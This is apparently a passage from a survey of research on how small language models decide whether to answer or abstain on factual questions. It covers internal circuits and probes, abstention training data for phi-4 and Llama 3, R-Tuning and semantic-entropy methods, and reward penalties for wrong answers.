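The final scores are close to a sum of contributions from many components. Some are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and others are layers that process each token separately. To find the components that matter for the margin, Nguyen and colleagues scaled each candidate by an adjustable setting from 0 (off) to 1 (full strength). They trained only these settings, so that the margin would rise on answerable questions and fall on unanswerable ones. They then continued the training while steadily pushing every setting up and, separately, while pushing every setting down. The components whose settings resisted make up what they call the commit-abstain circuit, which contains a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

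Components that promote answering tended to appear in earlier layers than those that promote abstention. On average, more than twice as many answer-promoting components as abstention-promoting ones had appeared by 70% of the way through the layers, but the numbers were nearly equal by the end. When a model declined an unanswerable question, the margin still moved towards answering until about 80% of the way through, then dropped sharply. When it answered one, the margin kept rising until about 90%, and the drop that followed was too small to reverse it.

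This account of an early push and a late, weak correction is a simplification. Nguyen and colleagues class a component as abstention-promoting if it adds more to the margin on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, so the label can cover a component that pushes towards answering in both cases. When they removed the answer-promoting components, 31.7% of decisions flipped from declining to answering and only 3.4% flipped the other way, although the models should have declined more. They attribute this to the removed components carrying much of the information that separates the two kinds of question, and the AUROC did fall by 0.17 on average after the removal.

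Strengthening the components that promote abstention reduces one kind of error but increases another. When the researchers multiplied the output of these components by up to three, models answered fewer unanswerable questions (19.7%, down from 29.6%) but declined more answerable ones (41.5%, up from 32.0%). Strengthening the components that promote answering did the reverse, and amplifying them much more almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions. But models still answered many unanswerable questions even after the researchers amplified the abstention components a thousandfold.

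The researchers improved on this trade-off by training a small separate network to decide from the same circuit's activity whether the model should answer. On held-out questions it chose correctly 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. A network trained on randomly chosen components did no better than the margin. HaMI, an existing detector that reads whole hidden states, reached about 79%, so the useful information is not confined to the circuit.

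Most of the improvement came from a drop in needless abstentions, from 32.0% to 12.7% of the answerable questions. By subtraction, the share of unanswerable questions that the model answered fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5%. The network is therefore much less useful for stopping false answers than its overall accuracy suggests.

Nguyen and colleagues also limit their claims to questions with no supported answer, so the claims don't cover wrong answers to answerable questions. Qwen3.5-9B's results in *Know2Guess* showed that a model can be good at declining the first kind of question and still rarely decline the second.

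### A model that declines by date

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, came closer to testing ignorance of particular facts. His benchmark, ConfabQA, has 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some concern events after the training cutoff, the date when the models' training text should end. The rest concern older facts, some well known and some obscure, and the obscure ones were probably in the training text. One obscure fact is that Rod Steiger won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. When asked who won, Qwen3-1.7B confidently named someone else.

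The table shows Qwen3-1.7B's results.

| Kind of question | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, before the cutoff | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the cutoff | 95 | 147 | 246 |
| All | 235 (30.0%) | 147 (18.8%) | 402 (51.3%) |

The model failed on 156 questions about older facts and declined none of them. All 147 abstentions came on questions about events after the cutoff, nearly all of which name a year. The replies usually began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Kazei concludes that the date triggered the abstentions, not uncertainty about the fact. A single rule can cover recent events, just as one can cover the Māori language in OpenAI's example. The date alone was not enough, though, because the model still gave wrong answers to 246 questions about recent events.

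Many of the benchmark's recent questions come from files designed to elicit refusals, and an automated check of 400 recent questions flagged 22 for a wrong answer key or a false premise and another 43 as ambiguous. A faulty answer key can make a correct reply count as wrong, but it cannot turn an answer into an abstention, so the pattern in the middle column should remain in a cleaner version of the benchmark.

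### What the question alone gives away

A probe can score well by detecting what the question mentions rather than anything about the model's knowledge. Kazei's probe used Qwen3-1.7B's hidden state to classify whether a question concerned an event after the training cutoff, with 98.2% accuracy. But a classifier given only the question's text reached about 95%, because the text usually included the year. The probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model internally represents where its training data ends.

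Kazei therefore trained four classifiers without access to the hidden state, using features such as the question's words, length, subject, difficulty category and the year it mentions. He credits the probe only with the accuracy it adds to the best of the four. Many earlier studies report that probes predict with 80% to 90% accuracy whether an answer will be right, but without a comparison like this one, such figures don't show how much of that accuracy comes from the model.

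The table gives the added accuracy, in percentage points, for two tasks. The first is distinguishing questions the model will decline from those it will answer wrongly. The second is predicting whether the model will answer correctly, tested on PopQA and TriviaQA, two public sets of factual questions. A dash means Kazei did not report that comparison.

| Model | Declined or wrong, ConfabQA | Right or not, PopQA | Right or not, TriviaQA |
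|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +7.4 | +4.4 | +9.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +16.3 | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +2.2 | +24.9 | +21.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | – | +5.8 | – |

For Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma, the hidden state contains information about whether the model is about to decline. The date alone cannot account for this, because the gain for Qwen was 9.6 points when Kazei used only questions about recent events. Some such information is expected, because the model computes its first word from this state. When Kazei converted the probe's weights into the words they favoured, the top ten were all forms of "as", the usual opening of Qwen's refusals. The probe had found the words the model was about to produce, which does not show that it had found the ignorance that should prompt them.

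### Signs that an answer will be wrong

The second task matters more for overestimation. If a model's internal state indicates that its answer will be wrong and it answers anyway, it is failing to use information it has. On ConfabQA, Qwen3-1.7B's internal state improved on predictions from the question alone by only 2.4 points, and it did worse than the question alone on obscure older facts. Both differences are within the noise. The gains on PopQA and TriviaQA are larger but still modest.

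In Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, the state added more than 20 points on both public sets. Most of the gain remained (20.8 and 17.7 points) when Kazei removed the questions Llama had declined, so the state carried information about which of Llama's attempted answers were wrong. A probe trained on one set of questions also transferred fairly well to another, keeping about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. In the same test, the probes for Qwen and Gemma lost all of their advantage.

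Size does not explain the gap, since Qwen3-4B has more parameters than Llama 3.2 3B but did little better than Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei conjectures that the gap comes from a stage of Llama 3's training in which Meta taught the model to decline questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. Llama's behaviour fits this conjecture, as it declined 97.5% of the recent-event questions it failed to answer correctly, compared with about a third for Qwen3-1.7B.

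The conjecture is plausible but untested. Llama and Qwen also differ in their pretraining text and the rest of their development. Kazei suggests testing the conjecture by changing the training recipe within one model family. Running the same probe on Llama before that training stage would also help. If the sign is already present then, the training may only have taught the model to act on it.

A model with a strong internal signal of its own errors may still have a weak signal that a question is unanswerable. Llama 3.2 3B had the strongest signal of its own errors among the models Kazei tested, but in the commit-abstain study it had the lowest AUROC of the ten models for detecting unanswerable questions.

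A weak probe result is also poor evidence that a model has no sign. Kazei's probes read a model's state only before the first word of its reply, and he notes that other researchers have found information about truth concentrated in the words that give the answer. A model might therefore produce a usable sign only after it has started to reply, when it is harder to decline.

### Declining starts with the first word

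Kazei tested whether the sign of an impending refusal has any effect by adding it to Qwen3-1.7B's state or subtracting it, once, just before the reply. He used 30 questions from each group, so the percentages are rough. When he added it at a strength close to the size of the state, 97% of the replies to questions the model had previously answered wrong opened with refusal words. Only 30% turned into real abstentions. The rest began with something like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer.

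Kazei got about the same 30% by starting the reply with the refusal word, without changing the model's internal state. The added signal therefore seems to control the opening of the reply, after which the model continues the text as usual. At the same strength, the signal also left Qwen with right answers to only 57% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

With the sign subtracted, Qwen gave wrong answers to 23 of the 30 questions it had declined and still declined five. It answered at most two correctly, so its refusals had withheld almost no correct answers. It still gave correct answers to 93% of the questions it had answered correctly before, which suggests that the habit of declining and the stored facts are largely separate.

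Gemma 2 2B responded similarly. Adding its own refusal sign at moderate strengths turned 30% to 40% of wrong answers into abstentions, compared with 3% to 20% for random changes of the same size. Llama gave too few wrong answers on recent events for a clear test. Kazei did not check whether these signs overlap with the internal signals other researchers have linked to policy refusals.

Kazei also used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a hidden state into a few recurring parts called features. One feature accounted for the opening of a refusal, and it was active in every abstention but also in 49% of the wrong answers. He found no corresponding feature that marked an invented answer. He takes this to mean that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default and produces an invented answer when the fact is missing.

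The evidence that the feature is missing is limited. The autoencoder was built for the pretrained-only version of Qwen and captured about half of the variation in the model's states. A sign that the model is inventing an answer could be in the other half.

### Familiar names

Other models seem to decline by default. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), Ferrando and colleagues found features in Gemma 2 that respond to people and things the model recognises. According to Kazei's summary, these features suppress the default. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported the same mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model of undisclosed size, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

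Such a model declines by default, and a familiar name switches that default off. But the model can recognise a name without knowing the fact it was asked for. Suppose it has read a minor politician's name many times but never learned where she was born. Her name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal, so the model has to produce a birthplace it doesn't know. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a misfire of the circuits that recognise entities.

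This could be a particular problem for small models. Recognising a name probably takes much less memory than storing the facts about the person, so a small model may recognise many people about whom it knows little. The same mechanism may also help explain why Gemma-2-9B declined most questions about invented things in *PHANTOMBENCH* but very few about real ones in *KGHaluBench*, since real names would be more likely to switch off the default. But the two tests also require very different kinds of reply, and nobody has measured these features in both.

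Kazei suggests that post-training determines whether a model answers or declines by default. He groups Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma 2 and Claude, but he bases this on how often Llama declines, not on known-entity features found inside it. If he is right, the same remedy could work differently in different small models. Qwen3-1.7B would need to learn when to decline, while a model that declines by default would need a stricter test of what counts as familiar.

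### Facts a model holds but does not produce

Models can also give false answers about facts they know, an error that *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People who know it was Noah still answer "two". Simhi, Herzig and colleagues produced such errors in their experiments. A later study by some of the same researchers, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues), found that a trivial change to the prompt could make a model give a wrong answer with high certainty to a question it otherwise answered correctly every time. A detector that looks for uncertainty would miss these errors.

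Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, argue that unstable recall of this kind is the main cause of hallucination in small models. They asked ten models with 7 to 32 billion parameters about 100 recurring events in 2020 and 2022, and collected 150 answers to each question. A separate program turned each answer into a set of numbers representing its meaning. The numbers for right answers were generally closer to one another than those for wrong answers. With 30 to 50 labelled answers to a question, the researchers could classify the rest as right or wrong with about 87% accuracy.

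Their data cannot support the claim about the main cause, because they kept only questions that a model had answered correctly several times, which excludes the clearest cases of ignorance. A few right answers out of 150 may also be lucky guesses, especially if an event has only a handful of plausible winners. The clustering does support the simple remedy of asking twice and declining if the answers disagree, but it is less useful for a new question, because someone has to label answers to that question first.

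Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, tested whether a model held a fact by examining the probabilities for the first token of its answer. They added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin an accepted form of the correct answer. In one example, the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The tokens "Saint", "St" and "C" together had about half of the probability, but none had more than 24%. A token that begins "Moscow" had 31%, so the model chose it under greedy decoding and got the question wrong.

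They count a wrong answer as a commitment failure if tokens that fit the right answer had a combined probability of at least 20%. The last column of the table covers only cases like the cathedral, where the model's first token did not fit the right answer.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Commitment failures, share of wrong answers | Wrong from the first token, share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
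| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 8.3% | 16% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.8% | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.4% | 28% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29.4% | 32% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8% | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.7% | 47% | 10.2% |

The figures for commitment failures tend to overstate what a model knows. In about 80% of these cases, the first token fit the right answer but the model then continued with something else, such as "Adam Levine" where the answer was Adam Smith. The probability of "Adam" counts towards Adam Smith even if the model was always going to produce "Adam Levine". The last column is a safer estimate, and it is below 9% for every model in the table with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

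Fine-tuning to follow instructions seems to make models assign a higher probability to these mistakes. Among the errors in the last column, the average probability of the wrong first token rose from 33% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama to 49% in the 70-billion-parameter one in the fine-tuned versions, but stayed around 30% at every size in versions with only pretraining. A user or program that takes a high probability as a sign of knowledge is therefore more likely to be misled by the fine-tuned model.

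Evidence from large models points further towards failures of recall. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), about 61% of a Claude model's errors on one test were on questions whose two underlying facts it had given correctly when asked for each separately. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reviews other work in which recall, rather than storage, limits leading models.

The balance is different for the smallest models. In 84% of Qwen3.5-0.8B's wrong answers, the right answer had less than a 20% chance at the first token even by the generous measure, so better recall could correct few of those errors.

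## Training data that teaches a small model to say it does not know

To teach a small model to admit ignorance, a developer has to find out what the model knows, then write examples in which it answers some questions and declines others. Microsoft published an unusually complete account of this work for phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model released in December 2024. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) report in *Phi-4 Technical Report* that without the extra training, the model would "almost never admit to ignorance". For example, it would make up a plausible answer when asked for the 297th highest-ranked tennis player. They had designed pretraining to pack in as much information as possible and taught the model its limits in later stages.

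### How Microsoft chose what phi-4 should decline

Microsoft's researchers started with trivia questions from collections such as TriviaQA. They ran phi-4 on each question several times to estimate its chance of answering correctly. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote four texts for each question: a correct answer, a reply admitting ignorance, an unanswerable version of the question, and a reply declining to answer that version. Microsoft calls the replies that decline to answer refusals, but they are abstentions, because no rule forbids answering these questions.

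The table shows how phi-4's own results decided what went into the training data.

| How phi-4 answered | Response in supervised fine-tuning | Pairs in preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | Correct answer | Correct answer over abstention |
| Usually right | Correct answer | Correct answer over abstention, and abstention over wrong answer |
| Usually wrong | Abstention | Correct answer over abstention, and abstention over wrong answer |
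| Always wrong | Abstention | Abstention over wrong answer |
| Altered question | Abstention | None described |

For a question that phi-4 got right in two out of ten tries, the fine-tuning example teaches it to decline, but one of the preference pairs still ranks the correct answer above declining. The preference stage therefore discourages declining too often as well as guessing. To answer a new question when it would be right and decline when it would be wrong, the model needs something in its internal state that distinguishes the two cases.

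Phi-4's preference pairs contained only the first five tokens of each response. An answer and an abstention usually differ from the first word, and Abdin and colleagues argue elsewhere in the Phi-4 report that comparing two texts token by token means little after they diverge. In Kazei's experiments, Qwen3-1.7B often started a reply with refusal words and then answered anyway. Phi-4 was probably less likely to do this because its fine-tuning examples contained complete abstentions.

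GPT-4o's instructions for writing abstentions allowed it to add relevant information, which phi-4 may not have known. An example meant to teach phi-4 its limits could therefore also train it to state an unfamiliar fact.

### What the training did to phi-4's scores

Abdin and colleagues measured the effect on SimpleQA, whose obscure questions small models rarely answer correctly. Phi-4 declined more of these questions as post-training progressed, but its official score also fell. The report explains why with a hypothetical model that always guesses, getting 6% of the questions right and 94% wrong. After training, the model gets 3% right and 3% wrong and declines the other 94%, which lowers its score.

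| Measure | Calculation | Before | After | Declines everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| F1 | 2 × right ÷ (all questions + questions answered) | 6% | 5.7% | 0% |
| One point off per error | right − wrong, per 100 questions | −88 | 0 | 0 |
| Hallucination rate | wrong ÷ all questions not answered correctly | 100% | 3% | 0% |

F1, the official SimpleQA score, combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy on the questions answered. Half of the trained model's answers are right, compared with 6% before training, but its F1 still falls slightly (the report gives 5.6%, rounding down). The trained model ranks higher if the scoring deducts more than about a thirtieth of a point for each wrong answer.

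At a penalty of one point per wrong answer, however, the trained model scores zero, the same as a model that declines every question, because its three right answers cancel out its three wrong ones. At a penalty of three points, it scores −6. The training in this example removes almost all of the false answers, but half of the answers that remain are wrong.

Before any of this training, phi-4's real F1 was above the 5.4% that Qwen2.5-14B scored. It fell to 3.7% after supervised fine-tuning and was 3.0% in the released version. An F1 of 3.0% means that phi-4 got between 1.5% and 3% of the questions right, depending on how many it attempted. The untrained model hardly ever declined, so its accuracy must have been close to its F1, above 5.4%. Phi-4 therefore lost at least two-fifths of its right answers, though some of those were lucky guesses, and other parts of the training may have contributed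 to the loss. Abdin and colleagues say that they chose the new behaviour deliberately because they considered it better for users than a higher score.

Consistent with that choice, Nguyen and colleagues found that the released phi-4 leaned towards declining far more often than Ministral-3-14B, a model of the same size.

Phi-4 still sometimes invents a biography when asked "Who is X?", where X is a plausible human name. Abdin and colleagues attribute this to the model's size and suggest giving it a search engine, which they expect to reduce such errors but not eliminate them. The form of the question may also matter, because the training data came from trivia questions, which mostly ask for one fact, whereas "Who is X?" asks for a description. Questions that ask for descriptions also led to more invented answers in Jung and Gonen's tests.

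### Other ways to sort the questions

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes a similar process for the Llama 3 models. Academic groups have published simpler versions. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) trained models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) mainly used Llama-2-7B-chat. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) used Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

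| Source | Answers per question | A question counts as unknown if | Training response to an unknown question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdin and colleagues | Several | The answers are usually wrong | Abstention written by GPT-4o |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Several | The answers are consistently informative and wrong | Abstention written by Llama 3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | One | The answer is wrong | Correct answer, then "I am unsure" |
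| Cheng and colleagues | Ten | At least one answer is wrong | One fixed sentence |
| Tjandra and colleagues | Ten | The answers differ too much in meaning | "I don't know the answer" |

Meta took short extracts from Llama 3's pretraining text and had the model write a factual question about each, answer it several times, and grade the answers. The questions it got wrong therefore concern facts that were in its training data but that it had not retained, or at least could not recall. For a small model, there are many such facts. The requirement that wrong answers be informative presumably filters out vague replies and existing abstentions, which need no correction. Meta's stated principle is that training after pretraining should teach a model to "know what it knows", not add knowledge. Kazei suspected that this stage gave Llama 3.2 3B its unusually strong internal sign of its own errors.

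Zhang and colleagues train their model to answer each question and then complete a sentence about whether it is sure. The model never learns to withhold an answer, but a developer can suppress the answers it marks unsure. The training examples always include the correct answer, even when the model doesn't know it, and other experiments found that training on unknown facts was harmful. Zhang and colleagues made only one pass through the data, which probably limited the damage.

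The results were scored by average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the method raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score by one percentage point or less on three tests and lowered it by 1.3 points on the fourth. The 13-billion-parameter model gained between 0.4 and 17 points. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of size, because on two of the tests the 13-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 7-billion-parameter one after ordinary fine-tuning.

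A variant of R-Tuning needs no answer key. It has the model answer each question ten times, then marks the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure. Models trained this way generally had higher average precision than ordinarily fine-tuned models whose confidence was measured by how much their ten answers to each test question agreed. At 3 billion parameters, the two scored 93.3% and 88.5% respectively on one test. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since ten answers can give only a few distinct levels of confidence. The result is still useful for a model on a phone, where answering every question ten times would be slow.

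The variant counts "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" as different answers. Tjandra and colleagues avoid this by having another model group the answers by meaning. They then calculate the semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Here p is each group's share of the ten answers. If all ten mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. An even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. The model learns to abstain on questions whose entropy is above a chosen threshold and to repeat its ordinary answer on the rest. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times also has an entropy of 0, so this method would train it to keep giving that answer.

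Tjandra and colleagues score a model by its distance from perfection, where 0 means every answer is right, 1 means every answer is wrong, and declining every question gives 0.71. On questions like those in training, the best version of their method lowered the distance from 0.380 to 0.364 for full-sentence answers and from 0.467 to 0.428 for short answers. Their own version of R-Tuning did worse than the model without this training in three of four settings. They used only 2,000 training questions from each source and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and they suspect these limits held back all the methods. The paper claims to cut hallucination rates by up to 30.1%, but that figure is the reduction in distance relative to the R-Tuning variant, not the reduction in wrong answers.

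### Where to put the cut-off

A cut-off between known and unknown questions implies a penalty for wrong answers. By the formula for the answer threshold, training a model to answer whenever it is right more than half the time implies a penalty of one point per error. Abdin and colleagues write only that phi-4 was "usually" right or wrong. If "usually" means more than half the time, their fine-tuning examples suit a user who dislikes a wrong answer about as much as they value a right one.

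Cheng and colleagues counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right, so the label depends partly on luck. A model with a 93% chance of answering correctly each time will get all ten right only about half the time (0.93 to the tenth power is 0.48), and two equally familiar facts can easily get opposite labels. Zhang and colleagues collect only one answer per question, which makes their labels noisier still, because a single attempt decides whether a half-learned fact counts as known.

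When Cheng and colleagues raised the cut-off, more of the training examples became abstentions, and the trained model declined more often and gave fewer right answers. They also trained one model on the data from every cut-off, with a line before each question stating a confidence level between 0 and 1. A user could then ask for more or less caution without retraining the model. Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state the penalty in the prompt is similar, but Cheng and colleagues trained the model to respond to the instruction instead of relying on it to do so without such training.

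Any single cut-off also labels half-learned facts as either "known" or "unknown". Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning-based Method for Expressing Knowledge Boundary of Black-Box LLM*, argue that neither label fits an answer the model got right with low probability, because "known" hides the model's uncertainty and "unknown" contradicts its correct answer. They add a third category for such cases. Their method trains a separate program to judge a commercial model's answers and does not directly concern small models, but a fine-tuning set could use the same three categories, with a hedged answer for the middle one.

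### How many abstentions to include

Cheng and colleagues found that a larger share of "I don't know" examples made the model decline more often. Fixing that share in advance, as the label-free version of R-Tuning does, is risky because it can mislabel what a model knows. Of the two invented models from the fine-tuning experiments, the large one knows 80% of 10,000 answers and the small one knows 30%. If a developer marks half of the questions as unsure for both, at least 3,000 answers that the large model knows will be marked as unsure, and at least 2,000 that the small model does not know will be marked as sure.

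Becker and colleagues kept the share of abstentions fixed, varied only the other answers, and showed that those answers matter too. In phi-4's preference training, data on hallucination and safety together made up only 1% to 5% of the mixture at each stage. A small number of abstentions can evidently have a large effect if the rest of the data does not counteract them, although phi-4 had already learned from abstentions in its supervised fine-tuning.

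### The answers that a trained model withholds

Cheng and colleagues counted a TriviaQA question as known only if Llama-2-7B-chat answered it correctly ten times out of ten before the training. 45% of their test questions met this standard. After supervised fine-tuning on its own "I don't know" data, the model answered 29% of all the test questions correctly and only 6% wrongly. But it also declined to answer 19% of all the questions even though they were known, which is about 43% of the known questions.

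Preference training reduced the loss of right answers. Cheng and colleagues paired the model's answers with abstentions, marking the answer as better when it was right and the abstention as better when the model had answered an unknown question wrongly. Right answers rose by almost eleven percentage points, to 39% of all questions, while abstentions on unknown questions fell by less than eight points, from 46% to 39%. The benefit did not carry over fully to Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, where the same model gave five more right answers per hundred questions than the supervised version but abstained on over eight fewer unknown questions.

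Cheng and colleagues' main measure makes these results look better than they are. Their "truthful rate" counts both correct answers and abstentions on unknown questions. Their best method scored 79% on TriviaQA, where a model that declined every question would score 55%. On Natural Questions, where only 25% of the questions counted as known, declining every question would score 75%, and no trained model scored above 72%. The measure also counts an abstention as justified even if the model had answered the question correctly nine times out of ten.

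Later tests on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters also found over-abstention, in which a model declines questions it could answer. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Llama-3-8B to decline questions it had answered wrongly, and it then declined 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. Becker and colleagues' method roughly doubled the share of answerable questions that Qwen3-4B declined. Neither study used the same data or definitions as Cheng and colleagues, who reported a figure of 43%, so the three results do not show whether over-abstention has improved since 2024.

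### Labels made for another model

Suppose that, out of 100 questions, one model knows the answers to 45, another knows 30, and both know the same 25. If a developer trains the first model on labels made for the second, it will learn to decline 20 questions it could have answered and to answer five it could not. The labels don't match whatever in the first model's internal state separates known facts from unknown ones. The model can still learn how often to decline, and perhaps which topics to avoid, but it will learn less about its own limits.

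Cheng and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7B-chat on labels made for two other models of similar size, Mistral-7B and Baichuan2-7B. The first four columns of figures are shares of all test questions, and the last is calculated from them.

| Labels made for | Right | Wrong | Declined, known | Declined, unknown | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 28.6% | 6.0% | 19.2% | 46.2% | 83% |
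| Mistral-7B | 18.4% | 3.3% | 27.7% | 50.7% | 85% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 8.9% | 1.7% | 36.4% | 53.1% | 84% |

With Baichuan's labels, over-abstention rose to about 81% of the questions Llama knew. Cheng and colleagues point out that the borrowed sets contained many "I don't know" labels, which made the model decline more often. That can explain the extra abstentions, but the last column suggests that the model also became worse at choosing which questions to answer. With Baichuan's labels it answered only about 11% of them. If those had been the questions it knew best, it should have got nearly all of them right, but its accuracy was hardly higher than when it answered 35%.

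Labels from a better-informed model would cause the opposite error, teaching a small model to guess. Sampling answers from each model separately avoids both errors, and generating ten answers to each question takes little compute with a small model.

### Questions that nearly have an answer

Microsoft's altered questions address a different weakness in the data. If every abstention follows an obscure or oddly worded question, a model can learn to decline based on the question's style. Meng and colleagues' simple word-based classifier used the same shortcut.

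GPT-4o had to keep the altered questions close to the originals. For "When did Amelia Earhart cross the Atlantic Ocean?", the suggested changes were replacing her name with "Edgar Greenwood" or asking how many times she crossed the English Channel. Each altered question had to look like serious trivia, without imaginary countries or obvious jokes, and GPT-4o rated its quality. Because the original and altered questions share most of their words, phi-4 had to decide whether to answer based on the words that differed.

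A model may not need training on altered questions to decline questions about wholly invented subjects. Cheng and colleagues trained their model only on ordinary trivia, yet it declined 98% of questions about invented entities in a set called ALCUNA. With an instruction in the prompt and no training, it had already declined 92%. Zhang and colleagues found larger gains on questions with false premises or invented concepts. Their 3-billion-parameter model declined 87% to 96% of them, compared with at most 5% after ordinary fine-tuning. They did not report how often it declined similar questions that had answers, so the high rates could also mean that the model had become unsure of most things.

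Replacing Earhart with Edgar Greenwood in the question probably teaches the model to decline when it does not recognise a name, while asking about the Channel probably teaches it to decline when the name is famous but it lacks the particular fact. Phi-4's invented biographies suggest that it did not fully learn even to decline unfamiliar names. Abdin and colleagues do not report the effect of the altered questions separately from the rest of the training.

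### Errors that the training does not reach

Zhang and colleagues describe the ability to decline as a "meta-skill" that a model can learn on some tasks and use on others. When they trained models on five sets of questions together, average precision improved on a sixth, unseen set. When they trained on only one set and tested on subjects left out of it, the method did less well, and ordinary fine-tuning beat it in two of the six comparisons, once with the 3-billion-parameter model and once with the 7-billion one. Tjandra and colleagues' method kept its small advantage on new sets of questions, lowering the average distance score from 0.425 to 0.406 for answers in full sentences.

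The limit is clearest when the errors are sorted by cause. Cheang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B complete 12,293 sentences about facts in Wikidata, and it got 3,506 right. For each wrong completion, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the rest of the sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

If the predictions changed by more than the average for correct completions, the researchers called the error an associated hallucination. An example is completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The model strongly associates Obama with Chicago, where he lived for many years, but he was not born there. If the predictions changed less, they called the error unassociated. An example would be saying that an unknown person named Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, because the name contributes little to the answer. There were 1,406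 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 correct completions and 1,000 abstentions, and tested it on 200 new examples of each kind. The table shows how often it declined to answer.

| Abstentions in training | Unassociated errors | Associated errors | Correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| On unassociated errors | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| On associated errors | 23.5% | 33% | not given |

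After training on unassociated errors, the model declined prompts that led to associated errors no more often than prompts it completed correctly. Training directly on associated errors barely helped, which suggests that the problem is not just a lack of suitable examples. Cheang and colleagues attribute it to the model's hidden states, in which unassociated errors form a distinct cluster but associated errors overlap with correct completions, because the model produces both by recalling something it has stored about the subject. A probe of the last hidden state had an AUROC of 0.93 for distinguishing unassociated errors from correct completions, but only 0.69 for associated errors.

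The tests used short completions, not conversations. The border between the two kinds of error also depends on the cut-off the researchers chose, but the difference between 82% and 28% is too large for a slightly different cut-off to remove.

Associated errors are also more common on the subjects people look up most. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. In the most popular group, 52% of completions were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. In the least popular group, 5% were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors.

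If the rates in the first row of the table hold for every group, the training would reduce errors on the most popular subjects from 48 per 100 sentences to about 16, and correct completions from 52 to about 37. A user who asks mainly about famous people would therefore see fewer false answers, but the share that are associated errors, which this training hardly affects, would rise from 29% to about 62%.

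Microsoft's question about Earhart and the English Channel targets much the same weakness, because it pairs a famous name with a fact the model lacks. To test whether such questions help, researchers could train one model with them and another without, then count how often each declines to answer instead of making an associated error.

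## Training by reward: the price of a wrong answer

A fine-tuning set fixes the response to each question before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For short factual questions, the grader is usually either a program that compares the answer with a list of accepted answers or another language model that judges whether it matches one. The points for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention determine which questions the model should decline, so the developer doesn't have to label them.

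### How points become habits

Most of the studies below use a method called GRPO. The model responds to the same question several times, and the training program compares each response's reward with the group's average. Responses above the average become more likely and those below it less likely.

Suppose a model responds to a question eight times, giving one right answer, four wrong answers and three abstentions. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, the average score is 0.125. The right answer is 0.875 above the average, and the wrong answers and abstentions are all 0.125 below it. Training therefore discourages abstaining as much as answering wrongly. Guessing sometimes earns a point, unlike abstaining, so over many questions the model stops abstaining.

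If a wrong answer loses a point, the average falls to −0.375. Abstentions now score 0.375 above the average and wrong answers 0.625 below it, so the model becomes more likely to abstain on this question. On questions where the model's right answers outnumber its wrong ones, the average is above zero, so training discourages abstention.

A penalty for wrong answers can also make a weak model decline too often. The table shows the total score for a model that knows the answers to 6 of 100 obscure questions.

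| Penalty per wrong answer | Answers everything | Abstains on everything | Answers only the six it knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | −88 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | −276 | 0 | 6 |

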